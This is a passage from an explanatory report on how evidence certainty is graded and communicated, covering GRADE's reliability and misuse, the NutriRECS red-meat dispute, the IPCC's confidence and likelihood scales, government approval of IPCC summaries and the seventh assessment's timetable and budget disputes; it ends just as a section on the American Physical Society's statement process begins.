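The raters agreed least about precision. Many outcomes had no combined estimate, so there was no single confidence interval to judge. Others had no accepted threshold for an important effect. Some raters also thought any evidence at all deserved a rating of at least "low", while others were willing to rate it lower.

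*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) reports a more favourable result. After two training exercises, participants rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. They agreed more when they used GRADE, and the researchers concluded that two trained raters were enough for a reliable rating. Reliability did not improve further when pairs of raters agreed on a joint rating.

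The results probably differ partly because of the training and partly because the material in Hartling's reviews was messier, often with no meta-analysis. Hartling's study had only four raters, who used a slightly modified version of GRADE. Together, the two studies suggest that GRADE is better than an expert's unaided impression, but that a single rating can still depend on who gave it.

### What Core GRADE simplified

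The rules have also been hard to follow because they were scattered across many papers. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, acknowledges that 20 years of publications had left users with out-of-date and poorly organised guidance. Core GRADE, a series of seven articles in the *BMJ*, is meant to replace that guidance with the essentials. It covers comparisons of one treatment with one alternative, from an individual patient's point of view.

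The series removes several choices. Earlier guidance let reviewers distinguish between small, moderate and large effects, which users found difficult, so Core GRADE keeps only two thresholds, one for whether there is any effect and one for whether the effect is important. Reviewers now classify each study's risk of bias as either low or high. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, say that lowering a rating by two levels for inconsistency is so rarely justified that users needn't consider it. Core GRADE lets reviewers raise a rating for only two reasons, a large effect and a dose-response relationship.

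The remaining choices can still change the result. In another review of steroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers must choose the smallest reduction in deaths they consider important, and thresholds of 5 and 10 per 1,000 both seem defensible. Reviewers who chose 5 would not lower the rating for imprecision, but reviewers who chose 10 would.

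When reviewers can't decide whether to lower a rating by one level or two, Guyatt and colleagues suggest asking whether "likely" or "may" better describes the result. This advice is practical but partly circular, because the rating is supposed to determine the wording.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Panels often make strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, which GRADE generally advises against. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined 456 recommendations that WHO had issued between 2007 and 2012 and graded for both strength and certainty. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) relied on evidence of low or very low certainty.

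Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016) examined the reasons in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*. Only 25 of the 160 recommendations fitted one of GRADE's five exceptions. In another 33, the panel had rated the evidence too harshly and should have rated it moderate or high. A further 29 were statements of good practice that hardly needed grading. The remaining 73 should have been conditional. That is less than half of the 160, but still about a quarter of all WHO's strong recommendations in the sample.

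WHO panels have practical reasons to avoid conditional recommendations. In *Going into the black box*, a study of how WHO writes its guidelines, people who had taken part in the process said that countries might not adopt a conditional recommendation and donors might not fund it. A panel that believes in a treatment therefore has an incentive to sound more certain than its evidence allows.

Other bodies have similar rates. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, found that 64% of the strong recommendations in Irish national guidelines were based on low- or very low-certainty evidence, or on no studies. They judged that more than 70% of those with at least some evidence fitted one of the exceptions, mostly because the guidelines dealt with emergencies, but none of the guidelines included this justification. Alexander and colleagues had accepted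 only 16% of WHO's recommendations of this kind as exceptions. Some of the difference must come from the subject matter, but the exceptions are also loose enough for a generous assessor to accept many more cases than a strict one.

Yao and colleagues compared "evidence based" and "consensus based" recommendations from US heart and cancer organisations, which use their own grading systems. The organisations usually choose the consensus label because the evidence is thin. Among the heart recommendations with low-quality evidence, 58% of the consensus-based ones were strong, compared with 38% of the evidence-based ones. For cancer, the figures were 32% and 27%. Panels may feel less bound by weak evidence when they call a recommendation a consensus.

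Some of these recommendations are sensible. For example, Yao and colleagues count as inappropriate a recommendation that doctors work out a patient's individual risks before heart valve surgery and discuss them with the patient. Few people would want a trial of that. Gordon Guyatt, a leading developer of GRADE, co-wrote both this study and the 2016 study of WHO. The two studies are good evidence that panels break GRADE's rules, but neither tested whether patients do worse as a result.

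### The red-meat dispute

The main objection to GRADE is that it undervalues observational studies and evidence about biological mechanisms. This matters most for questions that trials can hardly answer, such as how a diet affects health over 30 years. The objection became a public dispute in October 2019, when the NutriRECS group, whose members included Guyatt, published recommendations on meat in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

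The group's reviewers found that people who ate less red and processed meat had slightly lower rates of death and disease. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low because most of it came from cohort studies, which follow people over time, and the differences were too small to justify a higher rating. A panel of 14 then made weak recommendations that adults keep eating both kinds of meat at their current levels, though three members preferred a weak recommendation to eat less.

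This contradicted most dietary advice. In 2015 WHO's cancer agency had classified processed meat as a cause of bowel cancer, estimating that each 50 grams eaten daily raised the risk by about 18%. The agency considers both studies of people and laboratory evidence, including evidence on how chemicals from meat could damage the gut.

Nutrition researchers at Harvard and elsewhere replied that GRADE was designed for drug trials. Nobody can assign thousands of people to eat or avoid beef for decades, so evidence on diet will usually start with a low rating and keep it. They also objected that the group's review of trials relied heavily on a large study of low-fat diets in which the participants on each diet ate fairly similar amounts of red meat. Others criticised the group's leader for not mentioning research funding from a food industry body, which predated the three years that the journal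 asked about.

Smokers get lung cancer at more than 10 times the rate of non-smokers, which is enough for GRADE to raise its rating of the evidence by two levels, from low to high. Critics who said that GRADE would have dismissed the evidence against smoking were therefore wrong about lung cancer in smokers. Their objection is stronger for passive smoking, which raises the risk of lung cancer by about a quarter. Under GRADE that evidence could easily stay at low, although most experts accept that passive smoking causes cancer. A small increase in risk can also do great harm if millions of people are exposed to it.

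But small effects are also the easiest for confounding to produce. In the 1980s, observational studies linked diets rich in beta-carotene to less lung cancer, and beta-carotene's antioxidant properties offered a plausible mechanism. Two large trials then gave smokers beta-carotene supplements, and their lung cancer rates rose. Giving more credit to mechanisms would have strengthened the mistaken belief that beta-carotene was protective.

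Changing the starting point would not settle the argument either. Some reviewers use ROBINS-I, a tool that assesses confounding in each observational study instead of assuming it from the outset. Guyatt and colleagues say the final ratings should still be the same. Hartling and colleagues complained, more modestly, that GRADE starts a careful study with good adjustment for confounding at the same level as a crude before-and-after comparison.

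The critics have a stronger argument when several kinds of evidence agree. If cohort studies, short trials of cholesterol and laboratory work all suggest that a food is harmful, they are more convincing together than any one alone. GRADE has no simple rule for combining them. Reviewers can treat the laboratory work as indirect evidence, but they then rate it down for that reason.

Even so, the low rating did not oblige the panel to recommend that people carry on eating meat. The three members who disagreed had seen the same evidence. Eating less meat to avoid a small and uncertain harm may still be sensible if people don't mind giving it up. The majority gave weight to research showing that meat-eaters enjoy meat and are reluctant to change, and the panel left animal welfare and the environment out of its decision. A panel that valued those things differently could have accepted every rating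 and advised people to eat less meat.

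## The IPCC's scales for confidence and likelihood

Nobody can run a randomised trial on the climate, so IPCC authors have to combine measurements, physical theory and computer models, which GRADE has no simple rule for doing. They use the IPCC's calibrated language, with terms such as "high confidence" and "very likely", to state how certain they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written after a two-day meeting in California, sets out the rules in four pages. IPCC authors used the same note for the sixth assessment.

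Before 2010, the IPCC's three working groups expressed uncertainty in different ways, and O'Reilly writes in *Uncertainty*, a chapter of the Cambridge book on the IPCC, that each could choose its own approach for the fourth assessment. Confidence levels also had numbers attached, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC after the Himalayan glacier error, objected to putting such numbers on vaguely defined outcomes. The 2010 guidance note kept the confidence levels but dropped their numbers, according to the IPCC's *Annex A*, which compares the old and new guidance.

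### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give the same answer. Authors then judge agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement means how far scientists across the field, not just those writing the chapter, accept the finding. A few weak studies may all give the same result without persuading many researchers, in which case the evidence is consistent but agreement is low.

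Authors can use these two judgements to derive a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence. The combinations in between have no fixed levels, so two chapter teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report that without giving a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask them to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for subjects of major concern, and to explain why they are presenting such findings.

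If the evidence is overwhelming, authors can leave out these terms and state the finding as fact. The fourth assessment did this when it called the warming of the climate "unequivocal".

### Likelihood

The second scale is for findings to which authors can attach a probability, whether from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
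| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so it includes anything that is "very likely." The definition doesn't guarantee that authors chose the strongest term they could, though readers may assume they did. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give a more exact range, such as 90 to 95%, when they have enough information. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

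Which scale to use depends on how much the authors know about the quantity in question. The note gives six cases:

| | What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only |
| B | Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C | Its rough order of magnitude | The same as for B |
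| D | A range for it | Likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | A probability for an event or range | Likelihood |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution, or points along it |

In cases E and F, the authors should already have high or very high confidence in the finding, so they don't need to state the confidence level.

Whichever scale they use, authors must write a "traceable account" in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind a finding, the assumptions it depends on, and how they reconciled different lines of evidence. A reader who doubts a sentence in the summary can then find the reasoning for it.

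Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that they stick too closely to figures from earlier reports. One remedy they suggest, but don't require, is for each author to write down a judgement of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. A traceable account doesn't have to include these individual judgements, so a reader usually can't tell whether the authors' views were similar or widely spread before they agreed on "high confidence".

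### Tracing one finding

The sixth assessment's 2021 volume on physical science found it "virtually certain" that land will continue to warm more than the ocean surface. Temperature records already show this difference, with land warming by about 1.6°C and the ocean surface by about 0.9°C between the late 19th century and the 2010s. Land warms more because it is drier and loses less of the extra heat through evaporation, and climate models consistently reproduce the difference. Since several lines of evidence support the finding and there is little dispute among scientists, it clearly has robust evidence and high agreement. It could therefore be given a probability, as in case E.

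In the same sentence, the summary says that land will "likely" warm 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the ocean. This claim gives a range, as in case D, and is less certain. By the IPCC's definition of "likely", there could be up to a one in three chance that the true figure lies outside that range. A single sentence can therefore combine a nearly certain claim about the direction of a change with a much less certain one about its size.

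When governments met to approve the summary, Germany asked why the first part was not a plain statement of fact. According to O'Reilly, the authors replied that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference in the near term, or if global warming stayed low. The term remained. The answer was reasonable, but the summary's sentence gives no time period, so readers would have to consult the chapters to learn the reason for the remaining doubt.

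### How readers understand the terms

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested how the public interprets likelihood terms, first in the US and then with 25 groups in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. One sentence said that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent, which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority gave an answer in that range. Most people put it at around 70%.

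Participants in all the countries tended to read the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated the probability of likely events and overestimated that of unlikely ones. Interpretations also vary with language. In 2013 Adam Harris and colleagues found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did.

Budescu's group also tried printing the numbers beside the words. This doubled the share of correct answers for the most extreme terms and made interpretations more similar across languages. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that without the numbers, people would underestimate both the likelihood of some events and the severity of their consequences.

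Printing the numbers would take little effort, and the InterAcademy Council had already recommended in 2010 that the IPCC use them along with the words. The IPCC replied that it would highlight the definitions more often. The summary of the 2021 volume still defines the terms in a footnote and mostly uses the words alone in the text.

The experiments are limited because the participants were members of the public reading isolated sentences, while the IPCC writes mainly for governments. People's answers may also partly reflect their own beliefs about climate change, even when they are asked what the authors meant. But a misunderstanding that appears in 24 countries is unlikely to come from one bad translation, and IPCC authors have trouble with the terms too.

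### How authors use them

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin et al., 2022) describes a 2018 survey of IPCC authors working on the sixth assessment cycle. Respondents gave the range of probabilities that they thought best represented a finding described as "likely" with "high confidence". Only half of their answers fell within the official range of 66 to 100%. The share dropped to 18% when the finding was "likely" with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the share within that term's official range was 42% with high confidence and 20% with medium confidence.

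The test was fairly strict, because an author who answered 60 to 80% for "likely" would count as wrong. The drop between high and medium confidence is more informative, because the authors seem to have treated weaker confidence as a reason to change the probability. Their ranges became wider and moved towards 50%, even though the definition of "likely" does not change with the confidence level.

Familiarity with the guidance also varied by discipline. Among physical scientists, 87% said they knew it well, compared with 64% of social scientists and engineers. However, only 16 physical scientists answered the question. Some respondents thought the scales did not suit their subjects. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

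In a 2020 study, Scott Janzwood examined how authors used the terms in the special reports on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. The summaries of the land and ocean reports contained about 11 terms per page, compared with an average of about four in the fourth assessment. Confidence terms made up 94% of the total in the land summary and more than 98% in the ocean summary. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but had almost disappeared from the summaries, as had findings of low certainty.

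Janzwood also interviewed 14 authors and IPCC officials. All thought that summaries should concentrate on the most robust findings. One said there was too little space for low-confidence findings, and another said governments could fairly ask why the authors were reporting something they had little confidence in. Some teams wrote their text first and added the terms later, once they knew which findings would be in the chapter's summary. The authors were short of time, and many disagreed about how the scales fitted together. Most treated confidence as a direct translation of evidence and agreement, but two thought that stating it meant taking responsibility for the finding instead of only describing the literature.

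O'Reilly suggests that confidence terms have also become more common because authors know governments will ask how certain they are, so they add the terms in advance. A confidence level can therefore be a way to avoid questions at the approval meeting as well as a scientific judgement.

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the fifth assessment. In its Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low or medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average hardly changed between the chapters and the summaries. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

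Counting terms can't establish that, however. Plain statements of fact have no term, so the count leaves out some of the findings authors were most certain of. Authors could also use the same evidence to give a narrow range for future warming and call it "likely", or a wider one and call it "very likely". The narrow range may be more useful, but it would make the report look less certain. And scientists can agree that humans are warming the planet while remaining unsure how rainfall will change in a particular region.

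### Do the two scales overlap?

Some critics think the IPCC's two scales measure the same thing. Someone who is highly confident that a statement is true presumably thinks it is probably true, and on one common view, a probability is a degree of belief. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn have therefore asked why confidence can't be expressed in numbers too.

The usual reply is that confidence describes the quality of the reasoning behind an estimate. Two forecasters might both give a 70% chance of rain, one using a well-tested model and the other after a glance at the sky. A new satellite image should change the second forecast much more than the first. A government deciding whether to act now or wait for better research would want to know which kind of estimate it had.

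This is a good reason to have two scales, but the IPCC has not kept them separate in practice. Kause and colleagues note that some authors use the terms interchangeably, while others treat confidence as a judgement about the models behind a likelihood. The note avoids part of the problem by normally requiring high confidence before authors give a likelihood. But reports sometimes give a likelihood with medium confidence, and the note doesn't explain how to interpret the two together.

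The IPCC's statements about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, show why this matters. In 2013 the IPCC called a collapse this century "very unlikely", which means a probability of 10% or less. In 2021 it expressed "medium confidence" that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. The IPCC had become less sure, but someone planning coastal defences can't tell whether it now put the risk at 10%, 20% or more. Leaving out the number may have been the honest choice if the models were not good enough to support one.

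*Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) proposes making the relationship explicit by attaching confidence to a range of probabilities. Authors might have medium confidence that the chance of an event is between 10 and 20%, and high confidence that it is between 5 and 40%. This would be clearer but would take some training. Authors in Kause's survey gave wider ranges when their confidence was lower, whereas under this proposal a wider range has higher confidence.

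According to Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, several people who helped write the 2010 note have suggested a simpler change. It would replace the confidence levels with five descriptions of the state of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. The likelihood scale would stay the same. "Divergent" would be useful because "medium confidence" can now mean either a moderate amount of evidence or plenty of evidence that scientists disagree about.

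### Checking the ratings, and the seventh assessment

A direct way to test the system would be to collect old findings and count how many turned out to be right. At least 90% of those that authors called "very likely" should have. Nobody seems to have done this systematically, and it would be hard because many of the predicted outcomes are decades away, and findings that depend on the same models could all be wrong together. The categories are also wide. If authors call 100 findings "likely", anywhere from 66 to 100 of them could be correct without contradicting the definition. Confidence levels are even harder to test because they have no numbers attached, so no particular error rate would prove them wrong. One could only check whether high-confidence findings turn out to be right more often than medium-confidence ones.

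The IPCC has become steadily more confident in its best-known finding. It judged it "likely" in 2001, and "very likely" in 2007, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2013 it judged it "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause. By 2021 it stated as fact that humans had warmed the climate, which is a slightly weaker claim than that they were the main cause. This record is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the earlier ratings were too low or about right, because confidence in a true statement should rise as evidence accumulates.

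The lack of testing also matters for the debate about using AI in assessments. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for the Reading workshops lists assigning confidence and likelihood ratings among the things AI cannot do, partly because research had found general-purpose language models to be overconfident. IPCC authors have not been tested in a similar way, so nobody knows whether they would do better.

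The same document still cites the 2010 note as the basis for the ratings, and the IPCC does not appear to have replaced it for the seventh assessment. However, the workshop's organisers suggested that GRADE could complement the note with more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for studies of whether climate policies worked. They argue that confidence statements often rely on expert judgement that others can't replicate, and propose basing them on systematic reviews where these exist. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, co-wrote the paper.

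Their proposal covers only quantitative evidence on policies that governments have tried, so it would help the working groups on impacts and mitigation more than the one on physical science. It also works only if other researchers have done the reviews. Any broader change would now come late, since the IPCC had scheduled expert review of the first draft of the new physical science volume to end on 2 October 2026.

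## Government approval of IPCC summaries

Governments give final approval to the Summary for Policymakers, agreeing on the text with its authors in person. Critics think this lets politicians edit the science, while defenders think it is why governments take the reports seriously.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC's fact sheet on the subject describes three procedures, each for a different kind of text.

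| Procedure | Text | How governments discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every Summary for Policymakers | Line by line |
| Adoption | The longer part of a synthesis report, which combines the findings of a whole assessment | Section by section |
| Acceptance | The chapters and technical summary of a working group report or special report | As a whole |

Governments approve a working group's summary at a session of that group, which every member country may attend. When the full Panel accepts the report, it can note substantial disagreements, but it can't change the summary.

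After governments approve the summary, authors may change the chapters to keep them consistent with it, but they must list those changes in writing.

### Inside an approval session

The procedure took a few years to settle. In *The Politics of Approval*, the political scientist Hannah Hughes describes how oil and coal lobbyists and environmental groups could suggest wording for the first summaries in 1990. The meeting on that year's overall report ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other at the front of the hall. The IPCC wrote line-by-line approval into its rules in 1993. During the second assessment, a co-chair asked the lobbyists and environmental groups to leave the discussion to governments.

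A session now lasts about five days, and the scientists who co-chair the working group preside. Before it starts, governments send written comments on a draft, and the authors have roughly two weeks to revise it. Delegates often receive the new version only a day before the session, and sometimes an hour before.

Staff put a sentence on a screen, and an author explains the science behind it. Delegates object or suggest changes, and the co-chairs and authors offer new wording. Once nobody objects, the co-chair brings down the gavel and moves to the next sentence. If an argument goes on for long, the co-chairs usually send the sentence to a contact group, a smaller meeting of delegates and authors who look for a compromise to bring back to the full session.

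The authors' main power is to decide whether a proposed change agrees with the chapters, so a delegate can't insert a claim that the chapters don't support. This power protects much less against deletions, because leaving out a finding doesn't contradict the chapters. Hughes notes that the authors can't always stop a sentence from becoming vaguer or disappearing.

In 1995, scientists and delegates argued for two days over the word "appreciable", which the draft used to describe human influence on the climate. Delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected to it, and the session eventually chose "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. "Discernible" means only that scientists can detect the influence, while "appreciable" suggests it is fairly large.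 Scientists had only recently begun to detect the influence, so the weaker word may also have been more accurate.

Some governments are much better prepared for these arguments than others. A delegate who wants to change a sentence must find support in a report of more than 1,000 pages or in the IPCC's rules. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, six of 19 developing and transition countries had not reviewed any of the drafts for the third or fourth assessments, compared with one in eight developed countries. The people who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments also came from a fairly small group of countries, with 14 countries supplying 60% of them and the US, Germany and the UK alone supplying 34%.

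### How much the summaries change

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) covers all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. It compares the draft that governments received for written comment with the final text, excluding words in figures and tables.

| Summary | Growth, fourth assessment (2007) | Words deleted per 100 added | Growth, fifth assessment (2013–14) | Words deleted per 100 added |
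|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 25% | 7 | 20% | 13 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 17% | 47 | 25% | 12 |
| Mitigation | 53% | 11 | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis | 31% | 17 | 35% | 9 |

All eight summaries grew during approval, so governments evidently don't mainly cut text. The two summaries with the most deletions, on impacts in 2007 and mitigation in 2014, came from unusually tense sessions. Governments may have cut more because they disagreed. But Mach and colleagues suggest that the tension may have arisen because IPCC authors had rewritten those drafts so heavily before the sessions that delegates struggled to review them.

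They also classified each of the 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. IPCC authors made 598 of these, about two-thirds, before the session began, in response to governments' written comments. The remaining 288 came during the session and accounted for 46% of the added length. Before the session, the changes were mostly meant to make the text clearer, more rigorous and better explained. During it, a larger share added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. Changes of emphasis and balance, in which political pressure would be hardest to distinguish from good editing, rose from 12% of the changes before the session to 17% during it.

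The study is the best evidence on what approval does to a text, but it has limits. Christopher Field, one of its four authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced the 2014 impacts summary, so the researchers were partly classifying their own work. They knew why people had made each change, but an outsider might have classified some of the changes they labeled "balance" as concessions. The impacts summary also came from one of the calmer sessions. And a word count doesn't show whether added words explain a finding or weaken it with a qualification.

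### Figures that disappeared in 2014

The 2014 mitigation summary is the clearest case of governments removing material that policymakers might have wanted to see. The draft included graphs of greenhouse gas emissions that grouped countries by region or income. The approved version had lost three whole figures and ten individual graphs, and its section on international cooperation had shrunk from 677 words to 233.

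Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Under the existing Kyoto Protocol, a fixed list of developed countries took the lead in cutting emissions. Graphs that sorted countries by income would have drawn attention to rapid emissions growth in countries such as China, which were not on that list, and might have strengthened the case for asking them to do more.

In their written comments on the draft, both sides wanted the facts that suited them. China complained that the draft concentrated on emissions between 2000 and 2010 and neglected longer-term trends and emissions per person. Another comment, which Hughes matches to the position of developed countries, rejected a statement that those countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change because of their past emissions, arguing that developing countries had produced 48% of emissions since 1850. The summary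 could have included all of these facts without contradiction, but the governments couldn't agree on which ones to include.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly after the approval session that governments had treated text as unacceptable if it conflicted with their negotiating positions. The graphs missing from the summary remained in the underlying report, where far fewer people would see them.

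Politically sensitive passages aren't always cut, however. In 2013 the physical science summary introduced a carbon budget, an estimate of the total carbon dioxide humans can emit before warming passes a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. But the IPCC authors had expected trouble and prepared the relevant chapter sentence by sentence, and the passage grew from 145 words to 275.

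The outcome also depends on how a session is chaired and on the mood among delegates. Two of the 2014 draft summaries had a box of findings relevant to the UN climate convention's central aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Governments discussed the box in the impacts summary at length and it grew by a third, but they failed to agree on the one in the synthesis summary and it was removed.

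Governments had similar disputes over the 2023 synthesis report. The Associated Press reported that the session in Interlaken, Switzerland, finished two days late after rich and developing countries fought over emissions targets and financial aid for vulnerable nations. A synthesis report contains little new evidence because it draws on reports that the IPCC has already published. Governments therefore argue mostly about which findings the summary should repeat and how prominently. The authors can reject unsupported wording, but that does little to settle these arguments.

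### Is approval worth the cost?

Field called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. He argued that it is the only place where scientists can test their explanations on governments and where governments can help sharpen the message. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes another benefit: governments come to feel they own a summary's contents. A negotiator will find it awkward to dispute a sentence that their country has already agreed to.

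The US government joined the consensus on every summary of the sixth assessment between 2021 and 2023. The Energy Department's 2025 report, issued under a new administration, disputed much of the content of those summaries. Approval may discourage a government from changing its position casually, but it did not prevent this change.

Defenders also point out that the chapters survive, which is largely true because authors can change them after approval only for consistency. But some of the authors Hughes interviewed thought that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter. A finding dropped from the summary therefore effectively never reaches most governments and journalists.

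Governments can also influence the text through written comments before the session. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examined comments on the 2022 mitigation summary. It found that a government's requests, whether to add or delete text, were more likely to succeed if the relevant section had authors who worked in that country. The resulting changes were often substantial.

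Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments pressure authors directly, because authors employed by governments did not seem to favour their own country's comments. They think academics benefit when a report highlights research that their government is likely to fund. In an experiment with IPCC authors, however, the country behind a comment did not affect whether they accepted it. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to the artificial setting, in which each author decided alone and could not justify the choice by pointing to the full report. A more innocent explanation for the original finding is that authors and officials in the same country may know the same research and notice the same gaps. Either way, countries with many authors have an advantage that the approval session does not remove.

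On balance, the evidence suggests that approval seldom makes a summary false but sometimes makes it less informative, particularly about which countries are responsible for emissions. Governments would also be most likely to withdraw their support from a purely scientific summary over these subjects. If approval were abolished, the authors could publish the missing graphs, but some governments might then dismiss the whole report as the opinion of foreign academics.

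### The fight over dates

Governments can also weaken an assessment by controlling when it appears. They have failed six times to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment, first in Istanbul in early 2024 and then in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. The authors are already drafting the report. Governments agreed with little difficulty on the dates for the previous two assessments, according to IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*.

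The UN review behind the dispute is the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, held every five years. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports before the next one ends in late 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that more time would improve the science, make drafts easier to review and let more developing countries take part.

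In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates set up a contact group on the timetable only on the second day. The group produced seven options and cut them to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports these four, which are listed below. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session before governments could agree on one.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
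|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The countries had little left to dispute about the timing of the physical science report. For the mitigation report, the earliest and latest proposed dates were only ten months apart, but that gap determines whether negotiators have the report for this stocktake or must wait for the next one, in 2033. Even under the fastest options, only the physical science report would arrive before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two reports would arrive during the political phase.

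The case for a later date has some merit. The IPCC chose its authors in August 2025, so the fastest options leave about three years to finish the report, and governments with few climate officials would have to review several long drafts in quick succession. But some of the countries asking for delay also export oil, and would have reason to keep a report on cutting emissions out of the stocktake. An official from a developed country told AFP that some of the arguments were "quite obviously quibbling", according to The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026).

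Under consensus rules, failing to decide favours whoever wants delay. If governments disagree about a finding, the IPCC can record both views, but it has to agree on a single publication date for each report. According to Carbon Brief, Skea said in April 2026 that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The next chance to decide is in Singapore in March 2027, so if Skea was right, the countries that wanted later dates have got them without the panel agreeing to them.

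### Money and the US withdrawal

The deadlock also held up the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that they thought favoured a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have paid for meetings of authors or governments, even with money it already had, according to Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate quoted by Carbon Brief. Governments therefore resumed the suspended session online in the first week of December.

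The online format kept many delegates from taking part in the decision. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and fewer than 10 took part, according to a negotiator from Chad. Both sides of the timetable dispute say they want developing countries to have a larger role.

The IPCC said in its 4 December press release, quoted by Carbon Brief, that the new budget would let it "continue its work on all planned products". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the release optimistic and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. The budget was only partial, and Skea himself called it a "severe compromise".

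Part of the pressure on the budget comes from the United States, long one of the IPCC's largest funders. Its delegates did not attend the Hangzhou session in February 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that by the middle of 2026 the IPCC had received 19% of its approved budget for the year. Late payments by other members may explain some of the gap.

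After the withdrawal, the US government will no longer take part in the approval sessions, though American scientists can remain on the author teams. US officials won't be able to weaken the seventh assessment's summaries or defend them against other governments trying to weaken them. They also won't have agreed to the text, so the defenders' main argument for government approval won't apply to the world's second-largest emitter.

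## Position statements by scientific societies and the American Physical Society dispute

A scientific society can publish a view on climate change without any government's agreement. Its statement carries weight mainly because it is made in the name of thousands of scientists. Some members of the American Physical Society (APS) objected to the statement made in their name, in a dispute that began over one word and lasted for years.

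### How a society makes a statement

APS has more than 50,000 members. Any of them can propose a statement to its Panel on Public Affairs, according to APS. If the panel accepts the idea, a subcommittee writes a draft and the panel votes on it. The elected Council then comments, and the Board votes. All members have 30 days to comment, after which the panel revises the draft or drops it. A revised draft goes back to the Board and finally to the Council, whose approval makes it official for five years. The process can take up to a year.

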